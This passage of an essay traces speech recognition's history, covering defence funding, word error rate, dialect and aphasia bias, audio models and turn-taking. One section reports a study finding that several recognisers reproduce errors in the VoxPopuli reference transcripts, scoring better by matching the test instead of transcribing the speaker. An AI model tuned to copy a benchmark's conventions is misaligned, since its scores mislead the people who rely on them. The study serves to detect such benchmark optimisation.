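Defence establishments outside the United States also worked on speech. Britain's Joint Speech Research Unit, a government laboratory founded in 1956, developed vocoders and speech synthesisers. It later moved to Cheltenham, home of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In 1973 one of its researchers, John Bridle, published a method for finding chosen words in continuous speech. The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a military electronics laboratory in Malvern, also had a speech group. The two groups merged in 1985 under Roger Moore, and the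 government turned the resulting unit into a company in 1999.

In 1971 NATO set up a seven-country study group on automatic pattern recognition, which reviewed speech recognition in 1974. David Hodge of the US Army described the results at ARPA's 1975 workshop. He said Canada, Denmark and the United Kingdom had no defence-supported speech research. This is hard to believe of Britain, unless he was counting only projects that the Ministry of Defence paid for directly.

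Hodge's group found little to coordinate. Most European speech research took place in universities, and the researchers said they already learned enough from journals, conferences and personal contacts. Only secret work seemed to offer a reason to cooperate, and the Netherlands and the United States were the most interested.

Cooperation grew later. In the early 1980s, Beek and Vonusa contributed *General Review of Military Applications of Voice Processing* to a NATO lecture series in which Bridle and Moore also took part. Another lecture covered speech recognition in French combat aircraft.

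A later NATO group that dealt only with speech recorded noise in places such as an F-16 cockpit, a Leopard tank and the engine room of a destroyer. Few civilian sponsors would have had a reason or permission to record in a tank. British and Dutch researchers included many of the recordings in NOISEX-92, a standard collection for testing recognisers, and civilian researchers used them for decades. They could mix the tank noise with clean speech, for example, and measure how much a recogniser's accuracy fell.

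NATO now has a group that assesses language models for military use, according to the Royal Military Academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*. The description covers language technology in general rather than speech specifically.

### Would the field have grown without defence money?

Speech technology would very probably have developed without military sponsors, because telephone companies and computer manufacturers had their own reasons to pay for it. Automated operators, telephone banking and office dictation came mainly from commercial research. Telephone enquiry systems and two-way translation had civilian sponsors in Europe and Japan before DARPA gave them much attention.

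The civil programmes do not show how speech research would have developed without defence money, however, because they used results that defence money had paid for. SUNDIAL relied on hidden Markov models, whose training method came from the NSA's mathematicians in Princeton. CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, records that SUNDIAL's researchers tested their recognition of English sounds on DARPA's TIMIT recordings and compared the result with Carnegie Mellon's SPHINX. Carnegie Mellon, which had depended on ARPA's money, was also a partner in ATR's demonstration.

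Without military and intelligence sponsors, the field would probably have missed shared recordings and public tests most. A telephone company gains little by giving its recordings to competitors or publishing its failures. Civilian governments could have paid for common tests, but SUNDIAL, which covered four languages and two subjects, did not create one that the rest of the field adopted. Researchers would probably also have done less work on conversations between strangers, on very noisy radio and on languages whose speakers had little money to spend. Automated dictation and customer service might have arrived at about the same time, but with a few companies keeping more of the knowledge to themselves.

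### When companies became the main buyers

Public money paid for most of the 2009 summer workshop where Kaldi began. The 2017 workshop in the same series was the first without government support, and industry paid for all of it. Church, who attended, thought it had become harder to argue that the government needed to start up the speech business when companies were ready to spend far more. He worried that companies would pay for products and leave less room for speculative research.

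Koch and Peterson describe a similar change across AI, in which large technology firms began to replace government as the main outside influence on research. ARPA's entire speech understanding programme had cost $15 million, while Microsoft paid $19.7 billion for Nuance in a deal that closed in 2022, largely for its medical dictation business.

Defence departments have since returned to the field as customers. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These were for general AI models rather than speech research, although several of the companies' models can take spoken instructions. The 2026 contest for software to direct drones is the clearest case involving speech.

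The contest also shows that military sponsors have less power over researchers than they did in the 1970s. The Pentagon still chose the problem, as ARPA had in 1971, but it had to attract companies that did not need the money, and Google could afford to withdraw. A university speech group that turned down ARPA in the 1970s would have struggled to find another sponsor for work on that scale.

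## Does voice AI still treat speech as text to be recovered?

Military sponsors have lost much of their power over speech research, but some assumptions behind their programmes may remain, such as the idea that speech is text for a machine to recover. This idea combines three beliefs: that a machine can separate a spoken message from the speaker's voice and the setting, that every utterance has one correct transcript, and that a system with fewer word errors is a better system. Each belief has both civilian and military sources and still affects how well voice AI works.

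### Where the beliefs came from

The idea of separating the message from the voice came from the telephone business. Dudley designed his vocoder around it at Bell Laboratories, where Claude Shannon also developed his noisy-channel theory. When IBM applied the theory to dictation, it treated the speaker as part of the channel, so anything in the voice that did not help identify the words was noise. The armed forces took up the idea readily, and SIGSALY's users accepted unnatural voices as long as they could understand the words. But defence and intelligence agencies also paid for decades of research on speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices regardless of what they say.

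Courts and offices expected a single transcript long before DARPA did. A court reporter certifies one record of what a witness said, and a manager who dictates a letter gets one letter back. DARPA's early corpora strengthened this expectation because volunteers read most of the sentences aloud, so the recogniser had an existing text to recover. A Switchboard conversation has no text until a transcriber writes one, but researchers scored recognisers on it in much the same way. McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, notes that this makes Microsoft's claim of human parity somewhat circular, because Microsoft had scored its professional transcribers against a reference that other human transcribers had produced.

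DARPA has the strongest claim to the third belief, that fewer word errors make a better system. John Makhoul of BBN recalls in *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking* (2021) that the choice of metric was contentious at the time of the 1987 contest, and that researchers settled on word error rate soon afterwards. The measure also suits dictation, because it roughly counts the corrections a typist would have to make. DARPA made it the number laboratories used to rank one another. But the agencies clearly did not think counting word errors was always enough. They scored meaning in ARPA's 1976 tests, answers in the air travel tests, and searches in IARPA's Babel program.

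### Two right transcripts of one sentence

Suppose a witness says, "Um, I, I think he was, uh, he was driving." A word-for-word transcript has ten words. A tidied one has five: "I think he was driving." Both are defensible, since a clinician may need the hesitations and a reader of captions usually doesn't. Two machines transcribe the sentence:

| Machine's output | Error rate against word-for-word transcript | Error rate against tidied transcript |
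|---|---:|---:|
| I think he was diving | 60% | 20% |
| um I I think he was uh he was driving | 0% | 100% |

The first machine left out five words and got one wrong. The tidied transcript leaves out the same five words, so scoring against it counts only the wrong word as an error. The second machine made no mistakes, but the same scoring counts five of its words as insertions. The first machine therefore scores better, even though it misheard the most important word. Scoring programs often ignore "um" and "uh", but they would still count the repeated words.

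In *Beyond Single Ground Truth*, Choi, Teleki and colleagues measured this effect in about nine hours of interviews with 59 people. Thirty of them had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and can cause many false starts and pauses. Professional transcribers wrote three versions of each recording: a word-for-word one, a tidied one, and a legal one that kept hedges such as "I think" but could correct slips. One commercial recogniser, set to print every word, had an error rate of 9.8% against the word-for-word version, 10.5% against the legal one and 17.4% against the tidied one.

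The choice of transcript also changed the gap between groups:

| Recogniser's output | Reference transcript | Speakers without aphasia | Speakers with non-fluent aphasia | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Word for word | Word for word | 4.0% | 17.5% | 13.5 |
| Word for word | Tidied | 8.8% | 30.4% | 21.7 |
| Tidied (newer version) | Tidied | 7.8% | 21.6% | 13.8 |

Choi and colleagues argue that scoring speech recognisers only against a tidied transcript wrongs people with aphasia. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to someone as a person who knows things and tells others about them. In one form, people cannot make others understand an experience because their society has no concept for it. Fricker's example is sexual harassment before the 1970s. Clinicians already have ways to transcribe aphasic speech with its hesitations,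 which help with diagnosis. A test that accepts only tidied text counts those hesitations as errors, even if the recogniser transcribed them correctly.

This is a good argument against testing a word-for-word recogniser on tidied text, but the mismatch explains only part of the gap between the groups. The gap is still about 14 points when the output and the reference follow the same convention, as in the first and last rows. The mismatch also looks less unfair when the error rates are compared as a ratio, because speakers with non-fluent aphasia had 4.3 times the error rate of the others against the word-for-word transcript, but 3.5 times against the tidied one. Some of the researchers had worked at Rev AI, which made the recogniser in the table and sells a choice of transcription styles, so the company benefits from their conclusion.

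Choi and colleagues go too far when they extend the argument to unclear recordings. They cite an experiment in which eight trained forensic transcribers produced substantially different transcripts of the same audio, and call these legitimate interpretations instead of errors. Transcribers can follow different conventions about writing down "um", but whether the witness said "driving" or "diving" is a matter of fact, even if nobody can establish it from the recording.

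Differences in transcription style also matter in more ordinary speech. *Adapting Whisper for Regional Dialects* (2025) describes adapting Whisper to regional British accents for use in public services. Many of the apparent errors the researchers inspected were differences in spacing, spelling or how times were written.

### What an average hides

Word error rate counts an error in a name the same as an error in "the". If names made up 2% of the words in a dictated letter, a recogniser that got every name wrong and everything else right would have an error rate of 2%. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), a study of dictation software, counts errors in names separately. Speech Technology Magazine's *The Proper Noun Problem in Speech Recognition* describes a transcript in which "Sakhalin" became "saccline" and "Yamato" became "Amado", although the sentences remained grammatical.

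A low average error rate can also hide serious mistakes in otherwise good transcripts. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) tested an open-source recogniser on spontaneous speech by young British men. The recogniser transcribed most of the content correctly for most speakers, but every transcript contained some substantial errors. About 60% of the errors were substitutions, which can be harder to notice than missing words because the wrong word can look plausible.

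The clearest recent evidence comes from tests on spoken street names. In *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That*, Zhou, Bartelds and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Deepgram, Google and Microsoft on recordings of people in the United States saying street names, and found an average error rate of 44%. Together AI's *How speech models fail where it matters the most* (2026), a summary from the company where several of the researchers work, gives an average of 39% for 2,262 recordings of San Francisco street names by 78 people. One version of Whisper got 14% of words wrong in general speech but 27% of these street names.

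The models correctly transcribed 64% of the names spoken by people whose main language was English and 46% of those spoken by others. The researchers then looked up the transcribed names on Google Maps. On average, the errors would have sent the primary English speakers 1.26 miles from the right place and the others 2.40 miles.

Isolated street names are a harsh test because there are no surrounding words to provide context. A navigation app could avoid many of these mistakes by considering only streets on its map, much as ARPA's contractors limited their systems' vocabularies. The mistakes were also fairly easy to reduce through training. Zhou and colleagues generated fewer than 1,000 artificial recordings of names in varied accents and trained a small model on them. Its accuracy for people whose main language was not English rose by nearly 60% relative to the original model. This suggests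 that the usual tests had given developers too little reason to work on names.

### Whose words are wrong?

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy is a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Black and white Americans. The systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Markl and McNulty review this and other research in *Language technology practitioners as language managers* (2022), and attribute the gap to training data with too little African American English. Google's recogniser, for instance, had trouble with the "be" in "I be in my office at 7.30", which means the speaker is usually there at that time. Markl and McNulty argue that developers who choose training data are in effect making language policy, because they decide whose speech the technology handles well.

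Those recognisers are now out of date, but recent systems also have gaps. In *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, Jimenez and Kern (2026) tested YouTube's automatic captions, which have only one Spanish setting, on seven Latin American dialects. Error rates ranged from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinian speakers. But the comparison does not isolate dialect, because the Mexican recordings came from public talks and the others mostly from people reading sentences. The Puerto Rican volunteers also recorded in New York, San Francisco and London, so their speech may differ from that of people on the island.

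Transcription conventions can create part of a measured gap. Choi and colleagues cite a study of African American English by Heuser and colleagues in which scores varied more with the transcribers' conventions than with the choice of recogniser. This is a reason to check the reference transcripts before blaming a system, though recognisers that send people to the wrong street are still at fault.

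Some systems now handle foreign accents well when given whole sentences. McGuire tested five recognisers on English sentences read by 24 people whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish or Vietnamese. The two best had average error rates of 5.4% and 5.6%, on a measure similar to word error rate. These results are impressive because many of the sentences came from old books and contained words that learners rarely use. When people told a story from pictures, the best error rate was 6.3%.

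But recovering the right word can mean ignoring how the speaker pronounced it. *PEDBench* (2026) used recordings from the same collection to test whether models could detect mispronounced sounds. The best model scored 34 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The best score on recordings of children was 55. Some of the human labels were probably inconsistent, so the models may be somewhat better than their scores.

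*Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) gives two examples from Dutch. One child's recording broke off partway through the word "blazen", but the recogniser printed the whole word. Another child said "zoort" where the text had "soort", and the recogniser printed "soort". Such corrections would help in dictation, but in software that teaches reading they hide mistakes the teacher needs to know about.

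### Models that repeat the test's mistakes

A reference transcript can also be wrong. VoxPopuli, a widely used test set, contains speeches from the European Parliament. In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) looked for places where four recognisers all disagreed with its transcripts in the same way. They found at least one in 40% of the clips, affecting about 3% of the words. Human annotators had corrected the transcript the same way in 93% of these places.

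Lebryk and colleagues then tested 11 freely available models. In one clip, a speaker begins, "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript omits "Thank you". Six models omitted it too. Those six had the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, 5.4–5.8%, and reproduced 18–30% of the reference's mistakes. The other five had error rates of at least 6.5% and reproduced no more than 10% of the mistakes.

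Mistakes affect 3% of the words, and by a rough calculation, repeating 18–30% of those mistakes lowers a model's measured error rate by 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points. That is a large advantage when only about 0.7 points separate the sixth-best model from the next.

In another test, the researchers silenced numbers in audiobook recordings, and the most affected models still printed the correct number about 40% of the time. Some numbers are easy to guess from the sentence, but several models did worse on new recordings of the same kind. A further test used words with two spellings that sound identical, such as "anyone" and "any one", which both appear in the audiobooks' reference transcripts. Eight of the 11 models matched the expected spelling more consistently than if they had switched between spellings at random.

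The models could transcribe the missing words. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird report in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that all 11 models printed "Thank you" when an unrelated synthetic voice read the same sentence. Adding eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the original clips also made several models repeat far fewer of the mistakes. So something in the sound of the parliamentary recordings seems to prompt the models to follow the test's conventions instead of transcribing what the speaker said.

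It is unclear how the models learned to do this. The developers may have trained them on similar transcripts, or repeatedly kept whichever version scored best. Exposure to the test speakers during training does not seem to explain it. In a common version of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data, but the models did not repeat more mistakes for those speakers.

Lebryk and colleagues work for Hume AI, a voice AI company that promotes its own test. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), their paper, describes that test and argues that the public ones are inadequate. They therefore have an interest in the result, though they have published their code so that others can check it. They mainly recommend keeping test recordings secret, as NIST did in DARPA's contests.

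### Why researchers keep using word error rate

Word error rate is still easy to calculate and compare. Once someone has transcribed a recording, a free program can score any number of recognisers on it, and anyone can repeat the calculation. The measure has also been productive, as the long fall in error rates on Switchboard showed. Even critics such as Choi and colleagues used differences in word error rate to make their case.

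The alternatives also have problems. Choi and colleagues suggest reporting a range of error rates across transcription styles. One recogniser's range was nearly the same when it printed every word (9.8–17.4%) as when it tidied the speech (9.0–16.2%), although the two settings suit opposite purposes. They also propose listing the error rate for each style, which would be more useful to a buyer, but someone has to produce and pay for the extra transcripts.

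Another approach is to mark several acceptable versions of a word within one transcript. *asr_eval* (2026) describes software for this and shows that the method leaves many decisions to annotators. For example, "PlayStation" has several reasonable spellings in Russian, and an annotator may not know the correct spelling of a rare name. An annotator who accepts more versions will make every recogniser look more accurate.

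McGuire prefers match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator:

match error rate = errors ÷ (reference words + insertions)

Match error rate can't exceed 100%. If a machine transcribes "stop" as "do not stop", its word error rate is 200% and its match error rate is 67%. But like word error rate, match error rate weights every word equally, and 67% seems low for a transcript that reverses a command.

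Reporting separate error rates for important words is probably the most practical improvement. *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (Aksënova and colleagues, *The 1st Workshop on Benchmarking*) compares two imaginary systems for transcribing voicemail. One gets 3% of words wrong, including every telephone number. The other gets 3.5% wrong but gets almost every telephone number right, and nearly everyone would prefer it. NIST moved toward this approach in a 2021 evaluation by scoring capital letters in three languages as a rough guide to how well systems handled names. However, someone must decide in advance which words matter, and those words differ between a pharmacy and a court.

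### Do models that take in sound use it?

An assistant that transcribes a request before acting on it loses the speaker's tone of voice. Newer models process the sound directly, so in principle they no longer need to treat speech as text. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they often still behave as if they had only a transcript.

Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, tested four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, running three scenarios five times on each. In the first, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong, and it ended the call all 20 times. In the second, it played a bank officer and approved 19 of 20 transfers of $8,400 authorised by a frightened customer. In the third, a caller sarcastically agreed to volunteer at a food drive, and the system enrolled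 the caller all 20 times.

When the researchers played the opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the systems usually answered correctly. The researchers then told the systems not to rely on the words alone when the voice conflicted with them. Because of this instruction, the systems referred 15 of the 20 frightened transfers to other staff, but they still ended all but one of the calls with the crying person.

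The study used only three scenarios, with synthetic voices, so its exact percentages mean little. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tests 28 systems on 183 scenarios. Each scenario keeps the words fixed but varies the audio, which usually changes the right action. For example, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday while a medical monitor beeps in the background. Utility rules require a hold on the disconnection. All four leading systems identified the beeping, but none applied the hold, and three scheduled the disconnection.

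Mangla compared the systems with a pipeline that transcribed the call with Whisper and passed only the text to a language model. To pass, a system had to do better with the call's audio than with its transcript, by a wider margin than the pipeline did. Of the 23 systems that could be tested this way, 11 passed, but only one of the seven commercial real-time agents among the 23 did. The median score of all 28 systems was 0.34, the same as the pipeline's.

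The leading systems recognised most of the sounds about as often as human volunteers did, so their main difficulty was deciding how to respond. They did much better than the pipeline on emotional calls when the instructions included the relevant rule, but had no measurable advantage when it was left out. Mangla's recordings were also mostly synthetic. An AI judge approved many of them without a human check, although its ratings had agreed with people's on only a third of the clips that both rated.

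Training is a likely reason for this preference for words. Bartelds and colleagues describe two explanations from earlier research. First, developers often start with a language model trained only on text and train it to process sound later, so it continues to rely on words. Second, the part of the model that processes sound loses much of the vocal detail, and the language model doesn't use some of what remains. Higgs Audio v3, one of the models Lebryk and colleagues tested, joins the sound-processing part of Whisper, which was trained on recordings paired with transcripts, to a language model that was first trained on text.

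Models that speak also use text. Moshi, a 2024 model from the French laboratory Kyutai, predicts the words of its reply just before the corresponding sound, because its developers found that this improved the language. Such models still rely on text, but much of that reliance has moved from a separate transcription step into their training and internal workings. It comes most immediately from the vast supply of written language on the internet, which owes little to DARPA's speech programmes.

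Relying on words can also protect people. A bank that stops transfers whenever a customer sounds frightened will inconvenience people whose voices always shake, and a system that responds to tone may also respond to accent or age. But systems currently miss warnings in a caller's voice more often than they overreact. Mangla found that they carried out the routine request in 41% of calls where the sound required caution, and overreacted in 12% of calls where it did not.

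The best results on emotional calls came from describing the caller's voice in writing. When Mangla gave a text-only model such a description, it scored 0.76 on the emotional calls where the instructions did not state the rule. No audio model scored above 0.57 without a description. The descriptions came from the specifications for the recordings, so they were more reliable than any a machine could produce from a real call.

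## Does voice AI still treat the speaker as someone giving orders?

The systems that missed fear or sarcasm in a caller's voice usually still did what the caller's words asked. That fits an old idea that people talk to machines to give them orders. In this command model, one authorised person with busy hands and eyes gives a short order within a known task. The machine confirms the order and carries it out, and each side waits for the other to finish. Most voice assistants of the 2010s worked more or less this way. Some newer systems can listen while they talk and can make casual conversation, though many still get the timing wrong.

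### The machine as copilot

In 1974, Rein Turn, one of ARPA's consultants at RAND, proposed that a fighter pilot could give his aircraft the commands he would otherwise give a copilot, such as changing a radio frequency or reporting the state of some equipment. He thought a vocabulary of 50–100 words and a restricted grammar would be enough. Pilots would not want to say a command more than twice, and any longer exchange would defeat the purpose of using speech. The machine could also check the speaker's identity from his voice, which suits equipment that should accept commands only from certain people.

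Turn also imagined computers that would do more than take spoken orders. They would listen to people's discussions and point out errors of logic or overlooked implications, though he did not expect such systems before the 1980s.

Twenty years later, Weinstein's *Military and Government Applications of Human-Machine Communication by Voice* made a similar case for foot soldiers, who would find a keyboard awkward to carry.

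### When speech beats a keyboard

Cohen and Oviatt (1994), in *The Role of Voice in Human-Machine Communication*, compared such arguments with the results of experiments. Their paper appeared in the same volume as Weinstein's survey, but a civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, paid for part of the work. They listed five situations that may favour speech:

- the user's hands or eyes are busy
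- the device has little or no keyboard or screen
- the user has a disability
- pronunciation is the subject, as in a language lesson
- the user prefers to use ordinary language

There was fairly good evidence that speech was faster for people whose hands and eyes were busy. Parcel sorters improved their entry times by 37% when they said the name of a city instead of pressing a labelled key. But when researchers removed the work that kept the sorters' hands and eyes busy, speech was no longer clearly faster. Accuracy also mattered, as the F-16 trials had shown.

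Experiments on conversations between people gave less support to the command model. Teams that could speak solved problems two to three times as fast as teams that wrote to each other, but they exchanged eight times as many messages. When people explained by telephone how to assemble equipment, they often made two requests where a typist made one, first asking the listener to identify a part and then saying what to do with it. They also tended to make requests indirectly. A machine that expects one complete order at a time would handle such speech poorly.

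### Did the model come from the armed forces?

Military radio may be one source of the turn-taking in voice systems. On a shared frequency, a radio usually cannot receive while it is transmitting, so pilots hold down a switch to talk, use set phrases and repeat instructions to confirm them. The AFTI/F-16's voice system had a similar switch, and users held down a button to start the first iPhone version of Siri. *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time* (Sweezy, 2026) compares the delays of older voice AI to those of a walkie-talkie.

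These are only resemblances. Office dictation machines also had switches, and the Navy's carrier trial required a microphone that was always open. The rule that a machine should confirm what it has received also applies to other kinds of input. A US military standard, *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering*, requires a perceptible response to every input, but civilian design guides give much the same advice.

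Civilian influences on assistants are easier to document:

- **Telephone menus.** According to an O'Reilly handbook on voice interfaces, many principles of menu design still apply, including how to word prompts and recover from errors.
- **Science fiction.** Amazon executives have said that the computer in *Star Trek* inspired the Echo, the speaker that introduced Alexa. That computer serves a crew with naval ranks, so even this source has a military setting, though a fictional one.
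- **Text chatbots.** Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, write that OpenAI's earlier voice systems inherited their turns from language models designed for text.

Secretarial work is a mixed case. Siri came partly from DARPA's CALO project. The project's name echoes *calo*, Latin for a soldier's servant, but its goal was to do the office work of an executive assistant.

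Limited technology probably explains much of the similarity. A machine that recognises few words and often gets them wrong needs short utterances, a clear signal to start listening and a way to check the result. A bank and an air force would both arrive at that design without copying each other. Radio Rex, a toy dog of the 1920s, responded to its name long before ARPA existed. Defence agencies described the command model and paid people to build it, but there is little evidence that the designers of Siri or Alexa took it from cockpits. The intents and slots in those assistants have a better documented link to DARPA, but they do not determine when the user or the assistant may speak.

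### What ordinary conversation adds

People do not usually wait for silence before they reply. *TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 hours of English conversation between pairs of voice actors chatting, arguing, teaching, telling stories or working on something together. When one person took over from another without interrupting, the new speaker began a median of 151 milliseconds before the old one finished. Listeners can do this because they can predict the end of a turn from its grammar and melody, as the sociologists Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson argued in 1974.

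Listeners also say things like "uh-huh" to show they are following, without trying to take over. Linguists call these backchannels, and the recordings contain about four a minute. Cohen and Oviatt warned that it would be hard to build machines that give these signals in time, since delays as short as a quarter of a second can disrupt a conversation and make speakers rephrase what they said.

The command model leaves little room for repair, which means fixing misunderstandings as they arise. For example, a speaker may say, "Book me to Boston, no, Austin", or a listener may interrupt to ask, "Which Tuesday?" The model also assumes one speaker with a task, but a lot of talk has no task, and an assistant in a kitchen may hear three people, two of whom are talking to each other.

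### Why assistants interrupt people who pause

Until recently, most voice assistants used a separate program to decide when the user had finished. The simplest kind works like this:

1. It labels each short slice of sound as speech or silence.
2. When speech stops, it starts a timer.
3. If speech resumes before the timer reaches a set limit, it resets the timer.
4. If the timer reaches the limit, it declares the turn over and the assistant begins its reply.

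Suppose a voice assistant starts replying after half a second of silence. If a traveller says, "I need a flight to", then takes 0.7 seconds to remember the name of the airport, the assistant starts replying before the traveller can say it.

No fixed silence limit works well for deciding when a speaker has finished, because pauses within a turn are often longer than the gaps between speakers. In Jiang and colleagues' recordings, the median pause within a turn was 0.51 seconds, while the median gap between speakers who did not overlap was 0.38 seconds. A system that replied after half a second of silence would therefore interrupt the speaker during about half the pauses. A two-second limit would cause far fewer interruptions but add two seconds of silence before every reply.

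The opposite problem arises while the assistant is talking. If it stops at any sound from the user, an encouraging "uh-huh", known as a backchannel, will silence it. When Jiang and colleagues tested OpenAI's silence-based detector, it treated 46% of backchannels and noises as interruptions. "Uh-huh" and "uh, wait" start with much the same sound, so a detector needs more audio to tell them apart. The best system in the test detected 94.5% of real interruptions and mistook 11% of the other sounds for interruptions, but with a delay of about a second.

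### Models that listen while they talk

A full-duplex model does not need a separate detector. *An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes in the latest slice of the user's speech and its own previous output every 80 milliseconds, then decides what to do next. If it is silent, it can stay silent or start talking. If it is talking, it can produce the next piece of a word, pause briefly or give up its turn. A second model turns the output into sound.

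During the traveller's 0.7-second pause, such a model makes about nine decisions, and it can stay silent each time. If it is reading out Monday's flights and the traveller says, "Sorry, I meant Tuesday", it can stop, listen and start again. It learns when to do these things from examples, so it can still do them at the wrong time. It also has to run continuously, even in silence, and finish processing each slice within 80 milliseconds, or the delay will keep growing.

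Some of the conversations used to train voice AI come from defence research. Moshi's developers trained it on seven million hours of audio, then on material that included 2,000 hours of the Fisher telephone calls from DARPA's EARS programme. The callers talked over each other and murmured, as people normally do in conversation. These recordings were made to help agencies monitor conversations, and they have helped voice systems move away from treating the speaker as someone giving orders.

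Later systems may need much less training. Chen and colleagues adapted an existing model in about 30 hours on a single processor. Of the open full-duplex systems they compared, theirs was the least likely to start talking when the user merely paused.

OpenAI brought the approach to ChatGPT in July 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that can say "mhmm" while the user talks. It passes harder questions to another model and keeps the conversation going while it waits for the answer. Uberti and Malkani explain that a server still divides the overlapping speech into turns as the conversation continues, because ChatGPT's written transcript and parts of its analytics and safety systems need separate messages.

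### How well do they take turns?

Jiang and colleagues tested 14 systems, including detectors that cannot hold a conversation. The table gives results for five of the 14. A system got credit for detecting the end of a turn only if it responded within three seconds.

| System | Turn endings found | Mid-turn pauses mistaken for endings | Median delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenAI detector, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
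| OpenAI detector, silence and meaning | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| VAP, a research detector | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| Moshi | 23.3% | 4.4% | 0.70 s |

VAP, which predicts who will be speaking over the next few moments, had the best balance of accuracy and speed. None of the systems with few false alarms came close to the human habit of starting slightly early. The delays for Gemini and Moshi include the time to produce a reply, so the comparison with the detectors is a little unfair to them.

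Moshi had a low rate of false alarms because it gradually fell silent during long sessions, not because it waited for users to finish speaking. On the shorter recordings in the original Full-Duplex-Bench, a test from 2025, it started talking in about 98% of cases where the user had only paused.

Like the official air travel tests of the 1990s, this test of Gemini and Moshi used recorded speech, so the speakers could not react to anything the models said. People might pause less, or differently, when a machine answers them.

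Jiang and colleagues tested the commercial systems in June 2026, just before GPT-Live came out. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reports that the new model scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model. Speak, a language-teaching company, found that its tutor interrupted learners almost 80% less often than it had with turn-based systems. Learners pause a lot while they search for words, so they probably benefit more than most users.

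Newer tests cover more of what the command model leaves out. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests how systems handle several kinds of overlapping speech. *M3-DuplexBench* (2026), from the Japanese telephone company NTT, compares systems in English and Japanese, in casual chat and question answering. The systems' behaviour varied with the language and the type of conversation, so a good score in English is weak evidence that a system will do well in Japanese.

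Imitating human conversation may not always be the right goal. *DuplexGen* (2026) argues that a model trained only on people talking to each other may learn their general timing but not what they expect in a particular situation. Someone telling a story may welcome an "mm-hm" from an assistant, while someone reading out a card number may want it to keep quiet.

### Talk with nothing to carry out

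OpenAI says more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT, including those who only dictate. Some practise a language, tell bedtime stories or chat on the way to work. Amazon had already launched the Alexa Prize in 2016, a contest for university teams to build a program that could chat engagingly for 20 minutes. These conversations had no database query or completed booking to score, so people rated them.

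Some companions also speak first. ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people, starts conversations and suggests activities without being asked. In the command model, a machine would rarely speak first except to give a warning.

Unlike an order, which ends once the machine has carried it out, a chat can go on indefinitely, which creates a risk that users will come to rely on the machine emotionally. OpenAI tests its voice models for this risk and says it will monitor it after launch. In a 2025 trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT by text or voice for four weeks. Those who used it most tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The trial does not show that heavy use made them lonely, since lonely people may also use ChatGPT more.

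### Obedient female voices

Critics have objected to the character that companies gave voice assistants, as well as to users giving them orders. In a review of Li's history, Green calls the mid-century dream of speaking to computers gendered, because people saw operating a computer as clerical work and men typically did not type. In the United States, Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant all launched with female voices.

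UNESCO's 2019 report *I'd Blush If I Could* took its title from Siri's former reply to a sexist insult. It argued that a female voice which answers every demand, however rude, presents women as docile helpers. Yolande Strengers and Jenny Kennedy argued in *The Smart Wife* (2020) that companies design and sell many home devices as substitutes for a traditional housewife.

It is hard to show that assistants change how people treat women, so critics have a stronger case when they object to the choice of a female voice itself. Companies have replied that customers preferred female voices, which may be true, but the preference could itself come from the stereotype. The choice was also unnecessary, since Siri launched in Britain with a male voice. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female voice by default and asked them to choose.

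The assistant's female persona probably owes more to offices and telephone exchanges, where women did much of the work, than to the armed forces. Military aircraft did have female voices early on. Around 1960, the singer and actress Joan Elms recorded warnings for the B-58 bomber, because designers thought a woman's voice would get the crew's attention. But the crew only heard warnings from that voice and did not give it orders.

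Short commands also have a practical defence. Ammari and colleagues analysed logs from 170 Alexa and Google Home devices in 2019 and found that people mainly used them for music, searches and controlling other devices, such as lights. The logs partly reflect what those assistants could do at the time. But Cohen and Oviatt also reported that, for some service transactions, people preferred by two to one to fill in a form by speech or writing rather than express themselves freely.

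This defence supports keeping the command model for jobs like setting a kitchen timer, where a murmured "mhmm" would get in the way. It does not answer the criticism of servile voices, because a short command does not require a servile character, and a timer can respond to "ten minutes" with a beep. OpenAI still provides turn detection with GPT-Live for developers who want to build around separate turns.
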